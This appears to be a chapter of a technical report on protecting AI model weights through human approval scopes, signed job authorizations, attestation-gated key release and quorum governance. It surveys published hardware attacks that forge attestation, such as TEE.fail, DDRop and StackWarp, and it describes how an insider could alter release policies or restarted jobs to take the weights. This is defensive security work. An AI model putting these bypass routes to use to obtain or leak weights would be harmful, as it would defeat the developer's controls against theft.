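People have to approve most key releases before machines request them, so a developer has to choose the approval scope, which is the set of key releases that one human approval permits. The scope can be as narrow as one machine's request or as wide as every request for a key over its lifetime. A narrow scope produces more requests than people can read, while a wide one gives them time to read but keeps their approval in force for weeks or years.

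### Six scopes, from one machine to the life of a key

We can compare the scopes using the two systems from the last section. The training cluster has 2,048 machines and restarts 8.6 times a day during a 54-day run. The inference fleet grows from 200 machines to 1,000, and we assume it does this once a day and shrinks again after about an hour.

The narrowest approval covers one key release. The approver sees a machine's serial number, its measurement and the job it belongs to, all of which the software has already checked. If every machine needs a new approval at each restart, and each of two approvers spends one minute on a request, the cluster's 17,700 requests a day take 590 hours of work, enough to occupy 74 people full-time.

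This scope also protects the weights less than one might expect, because one data key decrypts the whole model. If the approved machine runs a program that leaks, it can send a two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit network link in about 27 minutes, and it keeps its key for 2.8 hours on average before the next restart. Refusing the other 2,047 machines would not prevent this. A narrow approval limits how much of the cluster a thief can use, but whether the weights get out depends mainly on the program.

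Giving each chunk of the weights its own key can limit what one wrong release exposes. A machine that loads a sixteenth of a model stored in 500 chunks needs about 31 keys, so a wrong release to that machine exposes only those chunks.

If an approval covers one job start, approvers can judge the request by who submitted the job, which program and data it uses, and how many machines it needs and why, and they can phone the submitter. But if every restart needs a new approval, they get 467 requests in 54 days, nearly all the same as the first. The approval lasts until the job next stops, so a thief whose job is approved by mistake has all 2,048 machines for 2.8 hours on average, about six times as long as copying the weights takes.

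One approval could cover a job and all its restarts and expire when the job ends. That would give a thief up to 54 days to act, and it would let an attacker use a restart to alter an approved job. The attacker could crash the job, edit the settings file that determines where it saves checkpoints, and let it restart under the old approval. The measurement therefore has to include such settings, much as Google's Borg checks a program's configuration along with the program.

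Legitimate changes then need new approvals too. If changes to code or data cause the same share of interruptions as at ByteDance, about 80 of the 466 interruptions would involve a new version, or three every two days. Engineers can reduce the number of new versions by writing the program to accept some settings within a fixed range. An operator could then adjust the learning rate, for example, without changing the measurement.

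A deployment approval covers every machine that runs one model for one service, up to a maximum number. The approvers see the program, the model, the place and the maximum, but not individual machines. For the fleet, they might approve 1,000 machines for 30 days, which covers every daily surge. The weakness is that, for 23 hours a day, an attacker who controls the scheduler (the software that starts jobs on machines) could start 800 more machines without exceeding the limit. On the training cluster, the same kind of approval would cover every job that works on one model.

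If people approve a software release instead, they examine the code, which largely determines whether an approved machine can leak the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a process with this scope. The model's provider signs the program and defines the release policy, and other parties register the hardware and software states that the key service should accept. Kubernetes, a system that starts programs across a cluster, can then launch copies that get the key automatically. None of the twelve published steps requires a person to approve a particular copy or limits the number of copies. The approval lasts until someone removes the version from the policy. If nobody does, an attacker can run an old version with a known flaw and still get the key a year later.

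In the widest scope, a quorum approves a key only once, when the developer creates it. The approvers know which model the key will protect, but not who will use it, on which machines or with what software. One wrong approval exposes everything the key encrypts. The developer can end the exposure by re-encrypting the files under a new key, but a thief who already has the old key and the old files can still decrypt them.

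The table applies all six scopes to both systems over 54 days. Each fleet expansion counts as one job, deployment approvals last 30 days, and only the row for software releases includes new program versions.

| One approval covers | Approvals, training cluster | Approvals, inference fleet | What one wrong approval permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key release | 956,000 | 43,400 | One machine, until it drops the key |
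| One job start | 467 | About 70 | Every machine in the job, until the job next stops |
| One job with all its restarts | 1 | 55 | Every machine in the job, until the job ends |
| One deployment with a size limit | 2 | 2 | Up to 2,048 machines (cluster) or 1,000 (fleet), for 30 days |
| One software release | 8 if the program changes weekly | 2 if it changes monthly | Any number of machines, until someone withdraws the version |
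| One key for its lifetime | 1 | 1 | Any number of machines and any software that the policy later allows |

Nearly all the reduction in approval requests comes from letting one approval cover restarts on the cluster and surges on the fleet. Widening the approval further avoids at most one or two more requests in 54 days, and it removes the limits on machines and time. A developer therefore has little reason to rely on the two widest scopes alone.

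### What a signed job authorization contains

For a job or deployment approval to work at night, the key service needs the people's decision in a form that software can check. A signed job authorization is a short file that lists what the approvers agreed to and carries their digital signatures. The same seven fields can describe a training job or an inference deployment:

| Field | Training job | Inference deployment |
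|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Hash of the starting checkpoint, and the run's number | Hash of the list of weight files |
| Permitted measurement | Training program, version 31 | Inference program, versions 11 and 12 |
| Purpose | Pretraining of one named model | Public service |
| Maximum number of machines | 2,080 | 1,020 |
| Site | Data centre A | Data centres A and B |
| Expiry | 60 days | 30 days |
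| Approvers' signatures | Two of five, neither of them the requester | Two of five, neither of them the requester |

A name is a weak model identifier because anyone who can rename files can attach it to different weights. *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a draft format for records of what an AI agent ran, includes a hash of the weights alongside the model's provider, ID and version. Large models consist of many files. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, describes a format that lists each file's hash and covers the whole list with one signature. Training changes the weights at every step, so nobody can hash them in advance. The authorization can instead name the starting checkpoint and let the run read only that checkpoint and those it has written.

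The inference deployment permits two measurements so that engineers can return to version 11 if version 12 fails at night. This also lets an attacker choose whichever version is weaker.

Purpose is the hardest field for software to enforce, because a key service cannot detect whether a machine is answering customers or a thief. Developers can enforce part of it by building separate programs for training and inference, and by fixing in the measured settings which network addresses each may contact. Approvers can also question the stated purpose, and auditors can compare it with the logs. The cloud company CoreWeave says its customers can authorize its staff's access for a defined operational need, and that the access ends when the activity does. Authorization for a public service needs an end date because, unlike a repair, the service has no clear end.

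Attestation identifies a chip but not the building it is in, so the key service has to check the site field against an inventory of which machines are at which site. Anyone who can edit that inventory, or move a machine without updating it, can bypass the site restriction.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) explains that a signature ties a person's identity to the contents of a statement, and that anyone relying on the signature must first decide whether to trust that identity. To count a quorum, the key service needs a list that links each signing key to one person. If an approver has one signing key on a laptop and another on a phone, signatures from both must count as one approval.

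### A restart and a surge without anyone awake

Suppose a machine in the training job fails at three in the morning. The scheduler removes its group of eight and starts eight spares. The other 2,040 machines kept their keys, so only the spares need to ask. Each sends the authorization's number along with its attestation, and the key service works through these checks:

1. It finds its own copy of the authorization, confirms that two listed approvers signed it, and checks that it has not expired.
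2. It compares the machine's measurement with the permitted one, and the files that the machine wants to open with the model identifier.
3. It looks up the machine in the inventory for data centre A.
4. It counts the machines that may still hold the key. The eight removed machines still count, so the spares bring the total to 2,056, below the limit of 2,080.
5. It releases the key to each spare and records the release.

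The removed machines still count because the key service cannot verify that they no longer have the key. A lease solves this by setting a time limit on a released key, after which the machine must request it again or erase it. With a one-hour lease, a removed machine drops out of the count within an hour. The limit of 2,080 allows four restarts in one hour, each with eight new machines, while the cluster averages one restart every 2.8 hours.

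With a 24-hour lease, the limit would have to be nearly 2,200 to cover a bad day, so about 140 unapproved machines could fit under it on a quiet day. A shorter lease allows a tighter limit but makes the cluster depend more on the key service staying up.

Leases also make the expiry date enforceable. Without them, the key service can refuse new requests after that date, but machines that already hold the key can keep it indefinitely.

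The fleet's surge follows the same steps. The scheduler adds 800 machines, and each passes the checks until the total reaches 1,020. The key service refuses the next machine, and someone then has to ask the approvers for a higher limit. The machines already running continue to serve customers.

Counting machines is harder when the key service runs as many copies, as Google's does. Each copy can check signatures, measurements and dates alone, but the copies have to share the count. If ten copies each counted separately to 1,020, an attacker could collect keys for 10,200 machines. The developer can instead give each copy a tenth of the limit, but then one copy may refuse a machine while another is still below its limit.

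A limit high enough for the daily surge is far too high for the rest of the day. Over 30 days the fleet needs about 168,000 machine-hours, while 1,020 machines running continuously would use 734,400. A developer could add a budget of 200,000 machine-hours to the authorization. The fleet could still grow to full size for an hour a day, but a hidden operation could use only about 32,000 machine-hours, instead of 566,000, before the key service stopped renewing leases. Someone would have to watch the total, because the cutoff would also interrupt service to customers.

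### Why one signature has to cover every field

Leaving the measurement out of an approval does the most damage. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a program running under Kubernetes normally identifies itself by an account, and a secrets service returns whatever its policy allows that account. Approving the account therefore approves any software that runs under it. An engineer could replace the inference program with one that copies the weights, and the approval would still apply.

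If an approval does not limit the number of machines, someone could run the approved program on a thousand extra machines in the approved data centre and pass attestation every time. They could then sell access to the model or use it outside the company's monitoring, without copying the weights.

An approval with no expiry keeps permitting releases until someone withdraws it. Such an approval for a 54-day run would still work three years later. By then the approvers may have left, and researchers may have found flaws in the approved program.

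A single signature also has to cover all the fields, so that changing any of them makes the signature invalid. If approvers signed the permitted program in one file and the machine limit in another, an attacker could pair a research program approved for four machines with the public fleet's limit of 1,020.

Valid signatures are still not enough, because an old authorization has them too. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a September 2026 article from the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that valid signatures alone do not give authority to a policy supplied by the requester. The machines in the example therefore send only the authorization's number. The key service keeps its own list of the authorizations in force and ignores any other.

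### How OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest compares

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in trusted execution environments, is developing the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format similar to the signed job authorization. It is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). He also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation article, which explains the manifest's contents.

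Four of the seven fields have a counterpart in WCM:

- **Model identifier.** The manifest identifies the weights, and it can optionally link to OpenSSF's signed list of files.
- **Permitted measurement.** The policy lists the approved versions of the serving program and the hardware evidence that a machine must provide. If the policy requires a GPU, the evidence has to cover the GPU as well as the main processor.
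- **Expiry.** The machine must renew its authorization at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it has to stop serving and erase the key. This is closer to a lease than to a final date, since an approval could in principle go on renewing for years.
- **Signatures.** The builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign.

The two signers represent two roles, not necessarily a quorum of people. If one employee controls the builder's signing key, that employee alone can approve a new program on the builder's behalf. To prevent this, the builder would have to require several people to agree before using the key. When the two signers are separate companies, the arrangement has an advantage over approval by colleagues, because one stolen administrator account is unlikely to give an attacker control of both.

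Siddique does not list a purpose, a site or a maximum number of machines among the policy's contents. The list may not be complete, and Help Net Security describes WCM as a way to decide when and where the weights can be decrypted, so the required hardware evidence may partly serve as a site restriction. A machine limit matters more because, without one, a customer with an approved program could run as many servers as its suitable hardware allowed. A builder who adopts WCM should check the specification for a limit and, if the format does not provide one, have the key service enforce it.

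WCM is a developer preview, and its specification has not reached version 1.0. OPAQUE released it with a software kit and a suite of 91 tests. In the public example, the key service releases a placeholder key to a program with the approved measurement and withholds it from a program with a different measurement. The example shows that the rule works as written, but it uses synthetic attestation and loads no weights.

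The tests have the same limitation. They use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, and the Agentic AI Foundation article describes them as a self-test, not independent certification. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. These runs are better evidence that the exchange works on real hardware, although only OPAQUE has reported them. They do not show how the format performs when a thousand machines send requests at once.

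Two of the weaknesses would remain in a finished version. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can produce attestations that look valid, and physical attacks on these chips are well documented. Renewal also depends on the serving program erasing the key, and the article notes that a change of state in Python code does not prove that the key has left the machine's memory.

### Approving each job or each deployment

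Approving each job makes it harder for a malicious engineer to run a job that copies the weights. Under a deployment approval, the engineer can start such a job at any time if it fits the authorization. Per-job approval requires two colleagues to see the job first, and they can ask what it is for. Each approval also ends with its job, so a mistaken approval does not last for weeks.

The colleagues can catch more when the jobs differ in ways they can judge. Inference servers barely differ, so approving each one would add only a count and an end date, which a deployment authorization already has.

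Research jobs vary more because their code often changes. An authorization limited to one measurement would block any job whose code had changed. The developer would then have to either permit any software, which gives up the main protection, or approve each new measurement, which brings back per-job approval.

Per-job approval could therefore add the most in research, but it would also be hardest to do well there. If two people each spent 20 minutes on every one of the 500 jobs that the AI agents in *Athanor* ran, the reviews would take 333 hours of work in total. Twenty minutes is also too short to find a well-hidden leak, such as RAND's example of a function that returns one weight at a time. If the two reviewers instead spent two days each reading the code of one confined environment in which all 500 jobs run, the review would take 32 hours.

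Without reading code, approvers can check whether the named person submitted the job. A phone call would expose a stolen account, but a security key that the submitter has to touch does much the same without involving anyone else. Neither works well for jobs that agents submit overnight, so it makes more sense to confirm the person once, when the agent's project begins.

Deployment approval is better when the program is stable and people review each new version. Per-job approval is justified when a job combines new code with direct access to valuable weights, provided there are few such jobs. If there are many, the developer should first reduce the number that access the weights directly.

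### What to approve for each kind of work

One authorization should cover a long training run and its restarts, with a small allowance for replacement machines and an expiry shortly after the planned end. New program versions need a second kind of approval, which the two people who review each code update under RAND's rule can give by adding the new version's measurement to the authorization during their review. The 80 or so changes in the example would then need no further approval.

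The authorization must not lapse by accident, because each idle hour on the example cluster wastes 16,384 GPU-hours. The key service should warn the approvers a week before expiry so that they can renew the authorization during working hours.

**Short research jobs.** Approvers should authorize a project instead of each job. The authorization would name the checkpoints, a budget of machine-hours and an end date perhaps two weeks away. Its measurement would cover a confined environment that gives researchers' code limited access to the model and blocks outside connections. Researchers can then change their code freely, but the protection depends on the confinement, so reviewers should focus on that.

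Some experiments, particularly in interpretability, need the full weights, and each of those jobs should have its own approval. Researchers can do much of their early work on older or smaller models whose theft would matter less, and the developer can let those jobs start without approval.

A deployment authorization fits public inference best, with a maximum number of machines and a monthly budget of machine-hours, renewed every 30 days. This is consistent with RAND's rule that one approval may cover a number of copies fixed in advance. The maximum should come from the service's own past peaks. A limit of 20 times the average, the highest peak that Kabakibo and colleagues found, would on an ordinary day leave room for a hidden fleet many times the size of the real one. Demand above the maximum should go to the approvers, who can investigate the cause.

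**Export of weights out of the cluster.** People should approve every export separately, whether the weights are going to another data centre, a partner's cloud or a customer. The developer's key service may no longer control the weights once they have left, and delaying an export by a day rarely does harm. Each approval should name the exact files, the recipient and the destination, and should work only once. The developer should encrypt the exported copy under a new data key, so that a leak at the destination does not expose the key the cluster uses.

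This is practical because exports are rare. If a developer makes five a month and three people spend an hour on each, that takes 15 hours a month. The approvers can use that time to call the recipient and confirm the destination. The rule only works if the training and inference programs cannot send the weights out themselves. Otherwise, approving a job or deployment would also permit an export.

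## Releasing keys automatically to machines that prove what they run

A signed job authorization specifies which software may receive the key. Before releasing the key, the key service must verify, often with no staff on hand, that the requesting machine is running that software. NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for running a proprietary model on a customer's own servers describes the full exchange. A developer can use the same sequence in its own data centres.

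### One release, step by step

Suppose a new inference server starts at three in the morning. The developer has already encrypted the weights and registered the reference values, which are the hashes and settings that approved software and hardware should report. The release then goes as follows:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that holds a complete operating system. (Intel calls its version of the technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.) The processor hashes the start-up software while loading it, so an administrator who swaps in altered software cannot hide the change.
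2. The verifier, which checks evidence for the key service, sends a nonce, a random number that it never reuses. The server must include the nonce in its signed evidence. Otherwise an attacker could record a healthy machine's evidence and replay it later from a compromised one.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign evidence about themselves. The GPU needs its own because whoever operates the server chooses which GPU to attach. *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on attesting properties of large models, therefore has the GPU prove its configuration before the virtual machine trusts it. This keeps the weights away from a GPU whose protections are off.
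4. The verifier checks the signatures, looks up whether the chip maker has revoked any certificates, and compares the evidence with the reference values. A genuine chip that runs an unapproved program fails here, and so does one with unexpected firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware).
5. The key service encrypts the data key so that only this server can read it. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the protected program creates a temporary key pair and puts the public half in its signed evidence. The host's administrator can intercept the reply but cannot decrypt it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source system for confidential inference, explains why the signature has to cover the public key. Without that, an attacker could attach a different public key to another machine's valid evidence.
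6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* bars the key from Kubernetes' own store of secrets and from any disk that the host can read, because an administrator could copy it from there.

The service must refuse the key if any piece of evidence fails to match. An attacker therefore cannot obtain the key by making a check fail, but an accidental fault, such as an expired certificate, also leaves the server without its key.

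Each release or refusal leaves a record of the key, the request and the version of the policy, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*. A developer who uses signed job authorizations should add the authorization's number to this record so an auditor can trace every release to the people who approved it.

### Preparing the model and placing the key service

NVIDIA's sequence begins with a finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider the end of training, when the weights may still be unencrypted on the training servers. A developer can secure those servers as well as possible, encrypt the weights, and immediately destroy the unencrypted copy. For models that need one of RAND's two highest security levels, the alternative is to train the model and encrypt its weights inside a trusted execution environment, so that even the developer's staff never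 have an unencrypted copy.

The other choice in their design is where to run the key service, and they compare three places:

- **The cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient, because it may already support attestation. But the provider can technically reach the keys, and so can anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account.
- **A key service on the developer's own machine.** The cloud account no longer controls the policy. The developer has to build a secure key service, though, and a mistake in its attestation checks could release keys to the wrong software.
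- **A key service inside the same trusted execution environment as the model.** The key never leaves protected memory, as RAND asks at SL4. Some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously and keep its keys in memory.

The second arrangement is closest to NVIDIA's if the developer runs the key service itself. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also separates the staff who control key release from those who administer the servers. By default, neither group has the other's rights, so a server administrator cannot add a program to the approved list. Edits to that list still need their own quorum approval.

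AWS, Azure and Google Cloud let customers set similar conditions on the use of keys. On AWS, a key's policy can require particular measurements from a Nitro Enclave, a trusted execution environment made by AWS, and the key service encrypts its reply so that only that enclave can read it. On Azure, a release policy stored with the key lists what a signed statement from an attestation service must contain. On Google Cloud, a developer can restrict a key to programs that run in Confidential Space, Google's protected environment, and whose attestation names an approved software package.

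A key-release condition can specify one exact build, or it can accept anything signed with a particular key. Accepting signed software avoids a policy change with every update, but whoever holds the signing key can then approve new software alone. The conditions also cover only the machine requesting the key, not how many others already have it, so a developer who wants to enforce a job authorization's limit on the number of machines has to do so in a separate service.

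The developer should also check that the condition for releasing the key covers the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe systems that attach an unprotected GPU to a protected processor, and they warn that this approach is not fully secure because the weights travel between the two unencrypted.

### From source code to an approved hash

Approvers who sign a measurement usually rely on someone else to tell them which source code produced it. NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, a design for training and running models on other organisations' machines, treats the person who builds the software image and the machine that builds it as fully trusted. If that person adds a line that copies the weights, the altered image still gets a valid hash, and a quorum could approve it without noticing the change.

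Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Two employees can then build the program on separate machines and compare the hashes before the approvers sign. An attacker would have to compromise both builds or hide a malicious change in the source code, where reviewers might find it. If a build is not reproducible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source code, but this takes longer.

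The measurement may also cover less than the approvers expect. In FLARE's AMD set-up, it includes the virtual machine's firmware by default, but it includes the operating system's kernel and start-up files only if the operator turns on an option. Even then, hardware attestation normally stops at the kernel, so the inference program can change without changing the measurement. FLARE extends the protection by placing a small program in the measured start-up files. This program obtains the key to an encrypted disk, and the system checks the disk's contents against stored hashes.

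FLARE deliberately leaves some files outside what attestation checks. It keeps site settings on a disk that the host can edit before the machine starts, and the application writes its log to another disk that the host can read. If a setting can redirect the program's output, or if the program can write weights to its log, an attacker can exploit either one without failing attestation. Reviewers therefore need to read the code that handles settings and logs as carefully as the code that handles the key.

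On shared machines, one measurement may cover several jobs. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* adds each job's identity and specification to the hardware-signed evidence. This would let a key service give one job the key while refusing it to another in the same virtual machine.

### Thousands of machines at once

Automated checks take seconds. *OpenPcc* measured 2.0 seconds for combined processor and GPU attestation, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start, on a server with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Collecting evidence and calling Intel's and NVIDIA's online verification services took most of that time.

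The training cluster in the earlier examples has 2,048 machines. Assuming the verifier can handle 100 checks a second, the last machine waits about 22 seconds if all of them request the key at once. With 8.6 restarts a day, the cluster loses about three minutes a day, compared with more than two hours if people take 15 minutes to approve each restart.

When each machine requests the key separately, the key service can check and count each request and refuse any of them. But all 2,048 machines then hold a data key that decrypts the whole model, even if each machine needs only part of it.

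A single loader reduces that exposure. It obtains the key, decrypts the weights and sends each machine its part over an encrypted connection, so a compromised receiver can leak only the weights it was sent.

The receivers still have to prove what they run, this time to the loader, which has to apply the release policy correctly. The key service records only one release, so a developer who limits the number of machines has to make the loader report every receiver.

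Copying can also be slow. Suppose an inference model is two terabytes and each machine has a 400-gigabit network link. One copy takes 40 seconds, so a single loader would need almost nine hours to supply 800 new machines one after another. If the 200 machines already serving customers each copy the weights to a new machine, and the new machines then help supply the rest, all 800 have the weights after three rounds, or two minutes. However, this gives every machine in the fleet control over which other machines can receive the model.

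Traffic between GPUs and between machines also needs protection. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the direct links between GPUs in a server, while the older Hopper generation leaves that traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* excludes inference across several machines on platforms that do not support it with confidential computing. A developer on such a platform would have to protect the traffic between machines another way.

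A local key cache is a compromise between these designs. An attested machine in each part of the data centre holds the data key and releases it to nearby machines after checking them. With 32 caches, each serves 64 machines. A brief break in the connection to the central service does not stop a restart. The table compares the designs on the training cluster, assuming that each cache also handles 100 checks a second and already has the key.

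| Design | Checks by the central key service | Machines holding the data key | Places that decide who gets the key or weights | Wait for the last machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine asks | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1 | About 22 seconds |
| One loader | 1 | 1 | 2, or more if receivers pass weights on | Depends mainly on copying |
| 32 local caches | None during the restart | 2,080 | 33 | About 3 seconds |

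The caches save 19 seconds per restart and create 32 more places where a bug or an outdated policy can release the key. They are worth using only if the central service is unreliable or far away.

A safer cache holds only the information needed for checking. NVIDIA offers one called Trust Outpost, which its product terms describe as a local store of NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. It reduces calls to NVIDIA without copying the developer's key. However, if its certificate data is a day old, a chip that NVIDIA has revoked since then could still pass.

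*OpenPcc* instead stores the signed result of a check for up to five minutes. This suits customers who send many requests to the same server, because 200 requests can share one two-second check. A key service has less reason to accept a stored result, because each machine normally needs the key only when it starts, and two seconds is a small part of the time it takes to load a large model.

### What the protection costs once the key arrives

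The larger cost comes from running the model inside the protected environment. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. Independent measurements range from close to that figure to much worse:

| Measurement | Source | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first word of an answer, small model on one H100 | *OpenPcc* | 6.7% longer (median) |
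| Speed of generating the rest | *OpenPcc* | 3.8% lower (median) |
| Delay between words, inference software adapted to the protection | Verma and Drean | As little as about 1% |
| Delay between words, unadapted software | Verma and Drean | About 30% to over 100% |
| Fine-tuning on eight GPUs | Verma and Drean | 18–32% lower throughput |

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference and would benefit from low figures, so their high figures are fairly credible. But they ran most tests only once, so small differences may be noise.

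Their explanation is that calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, but everything sent between the processor and the GPU takes longer because it has to pass through a shared staging area and the processor encrypts it in software on the way. On a Blackwell B300, sending the GPU one instruction took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. Inference software that sends fewer instructions, or doesn't wait for each reply, avoids most of the delay.

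Loading weights involves a lot of this traffic. The fastest method without protection moved 55.7 gigabytes a second to the GPU, and the fastest with protection moved 15. At those rates, moving a terabyte over one connection takes 18 seconds without protection and 67 with it. The extra 49 seconds is more than 20 times as long as the attestation, so a developer who wants faster start-up should work on loading first.

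The slowdown could determine whether a developer uses this protection for training. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, ran 18–21% slower in the tests. At that rate, a 54-day training run would take 66 to 68 days. The slowdown may be different across thousands of machines, because these tests used a single server. A developer who trains without the protection can still release keys automatically, but a server administrator could then read the key from memory. Defence against insiders would depend much more on controlling who can log in.

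### What a valid proof leaves open

Even with good measurements, attestation cannot show that approved software is harmless. NVIDIA's threat model excludes flaws in the software, a malicious program supplied by the model's provider, and a compromised administrator of the key service.

Attestation also describes the program as it was when it started. FLARE checks the boot process once and leaves later checks to the application. If an attacker exploits a bug to break into the running program, the start-up measurement stays the same, so the machine could renew an hourly lease with accurate evidence while the attacker copies the weights. Detecting the break-in therefore requires something besides leases, such as monitoring outgoing traffic.

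The evidence also does not show that anyone wants the job to run, and a signed job authorization only partly solves this problem. The key service can do more by comparing each request with the scheduler's records and refusing any machine that was not started by a known job. This works only if the engineer cannot also edit those records.

A key service also can't be sure which machine is at the other end of its connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The protocol checks what software the other end runs but doesn't identify the server.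 A key service should therefore also check that the chip's identity is in its own inventory, although this doesn't help if the attacker has compromised a machine in that inventory.

The developer may also depend on outside companies to check the evidence. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a commercial confidential inference service, lists Intel's attestation service among the components that customers must trust, along with the processor, the GPU and their firmware, some of which is closed source. If an attacker could sign results as the attestation service, a key service that relied on it would release keys without a genuine machine behind the request.

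### When an attacker forges the proof

Attestation rests on secrets inside the chips, and researchers have extracted or bypassed them several times since October 2025. Two of the attacks require physical access:

- **TEE.fail (October 2025).** Researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. They extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. With extracted attestation keys they could also pass NVIDIA's GPU checks while running AI programs without any protection. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.
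- **DDRop (September 2026).** De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small circuit board that makes the processor read old data from memory as if it were current. They could install it in minutes, and on Intel machines they forged attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost under $200. Both companies replied that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat models, and the researchers say that no simple software patch is possible.

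A developer can reduce these risks with guards, cameras and locked racks, but in a rented data centre it has to rely on the landlord for them. Software-only attacks are harder to contain because an administrator can carry them out remotely.

Researchers have found several attacks on the hardware security protections in AMD processors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an April 2026 attack in which malicious motherboard firmware lets the host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. It worked every time in the researchers' tests, and AMD issued firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) achieved much the same result by attacking Infinity Fabric in a different way.

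StackWarp, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2026, lets an attacker take over a program while its attestation report remains genuine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD rated the flaw medium severity and had released updates for most affected products in 2025.

Firmware updates help only if the release policy requires them. *OpenPcc*'s policy accepts Intel processors with outdated firmware, which keeps more machines available but could admit one with a published flaw. Requiring current firmware may not be enough on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key so that an old version cannot pass for a new one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind those keys using software alone, so an attacker with that secret could present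 an outdated processor as fully updated. A developer with valuable weights should probably not release keys to that generation of processors.

One forged report can be enough to obtain the data key. Suppose an attacker controls a single server and claims it is a spare for the 54-day training run. The authorization is genuine, the report shows the expected measurement, and the machine count is below the limit, so the key service releases the key at once, without any approver seeing the request.

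The inventory and scheduler checks make the attack harder because the forged request must come from a listed chip when a request is scheduled. Using separate keys for each part of the model reduces the loss from one forged request, provided the service detects when a machine returns for the other keys. An attacker who controls a real spare machine can still meet these conditions, and a server administrator may have that control.

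People can act earlier by controlling the changes that make such an attack possible. Two people should approve any addition to the chip inventory and any change to server firmware, and two should be present when someone opens a server that handles weights. New servers and firmware updates usually arrive in batches on working days, so these approvals do not delay a restart at night.

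## Placing a quorum over the policy, the root key or the key shares

An administrator who can edit the rules that the checks in the last section follow can obtain the weights without forging a chip's signature.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes this attack from the threats its design protects against. It also assigns the reference values, the release policy, the configuration of the key storage system and the audit of releases to one party, the key-release authority. A dishonest administrator may therefore control the record that should expose the theft. A developer should at least send a copy of that record to people outside the key service's team.

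With common software, the attack can take a single command. The open-source project Confidential Containers uses a key broker called Trustee, which checks attestation and releases secrets. According to the project's *Policies*, the holder of the administrator's private key can replace the release policy, and one ready-made replacement is "allow-all". An example configuration from Red Hat gives Trustee one administrator key. Even Trustee's default policy accepts a request from any real trusted execution environment, whatever software runs inside.

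A developer can replace this one administrator with several people in three ways, each of which blocks a different route to the weights. The group can vote on changes to the release policy, control the root key jointly, or hold shares of the key so that no single holder can decrypt anything.

### A vote on every policy change

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is software for building services whose rules change only by vote. Each service runs inside trusted execution environments, so the people running its machines cannot quietly edit those rules. Microsoft's *Governance* describes a group of members and a script, called the constitution, that determines which proposals pass.

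Suppose a developer builds its key service on CCF with three members, and its engineers want to admit version 13 of the inference program. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* gives the sequence:

1. A member writes a proposal that contains the new measurement, signs it and submits it. The constitution checks its format and leaves it open for votes.
2. Each member reads the proposal and submits a signed ballot. The ballot is a short program that returns yes or no, so it can compare the proposal with the exact text the member expects.
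3. After each ballot, the service runs all the ballots again on its current data and passes the count to the constitution. In Microsoft's example, two votes out of three are enough.
4. The service applies the change at once. Any machine that proves it runs version 13 can now get the key, at any hour, if it also meets the other rules.
5. The proposal and all the votes stay in a ledger in readable form. An auditor can later see who admitted version 13 and who objected.

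In Microsoft's example, the proposer votes yes, the second member votes no and the third member's yes carries the proposal. An attacker who controls one member's account would therefore need only one more vote. The developer can write a constitution that ignores the proposer's vote, just as the signed job authorizations don't count the requester's approval. With three members, one person on holiday could then block every change, so a group of five works better.

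The change also takes effect as soon as the deciding vote arrives, whereas RAND asks for a 24-hour wait at SL4. A developer could add this wait by having the key service reject each new measurement for its first 24 hours. Phala, which runs programs in trusted execution environments, delays its own governance changes in a similar way. A proposal to shorten the delay is subject to the existing delay, so an attacker cannot avoid the wait by first setting it to zero.

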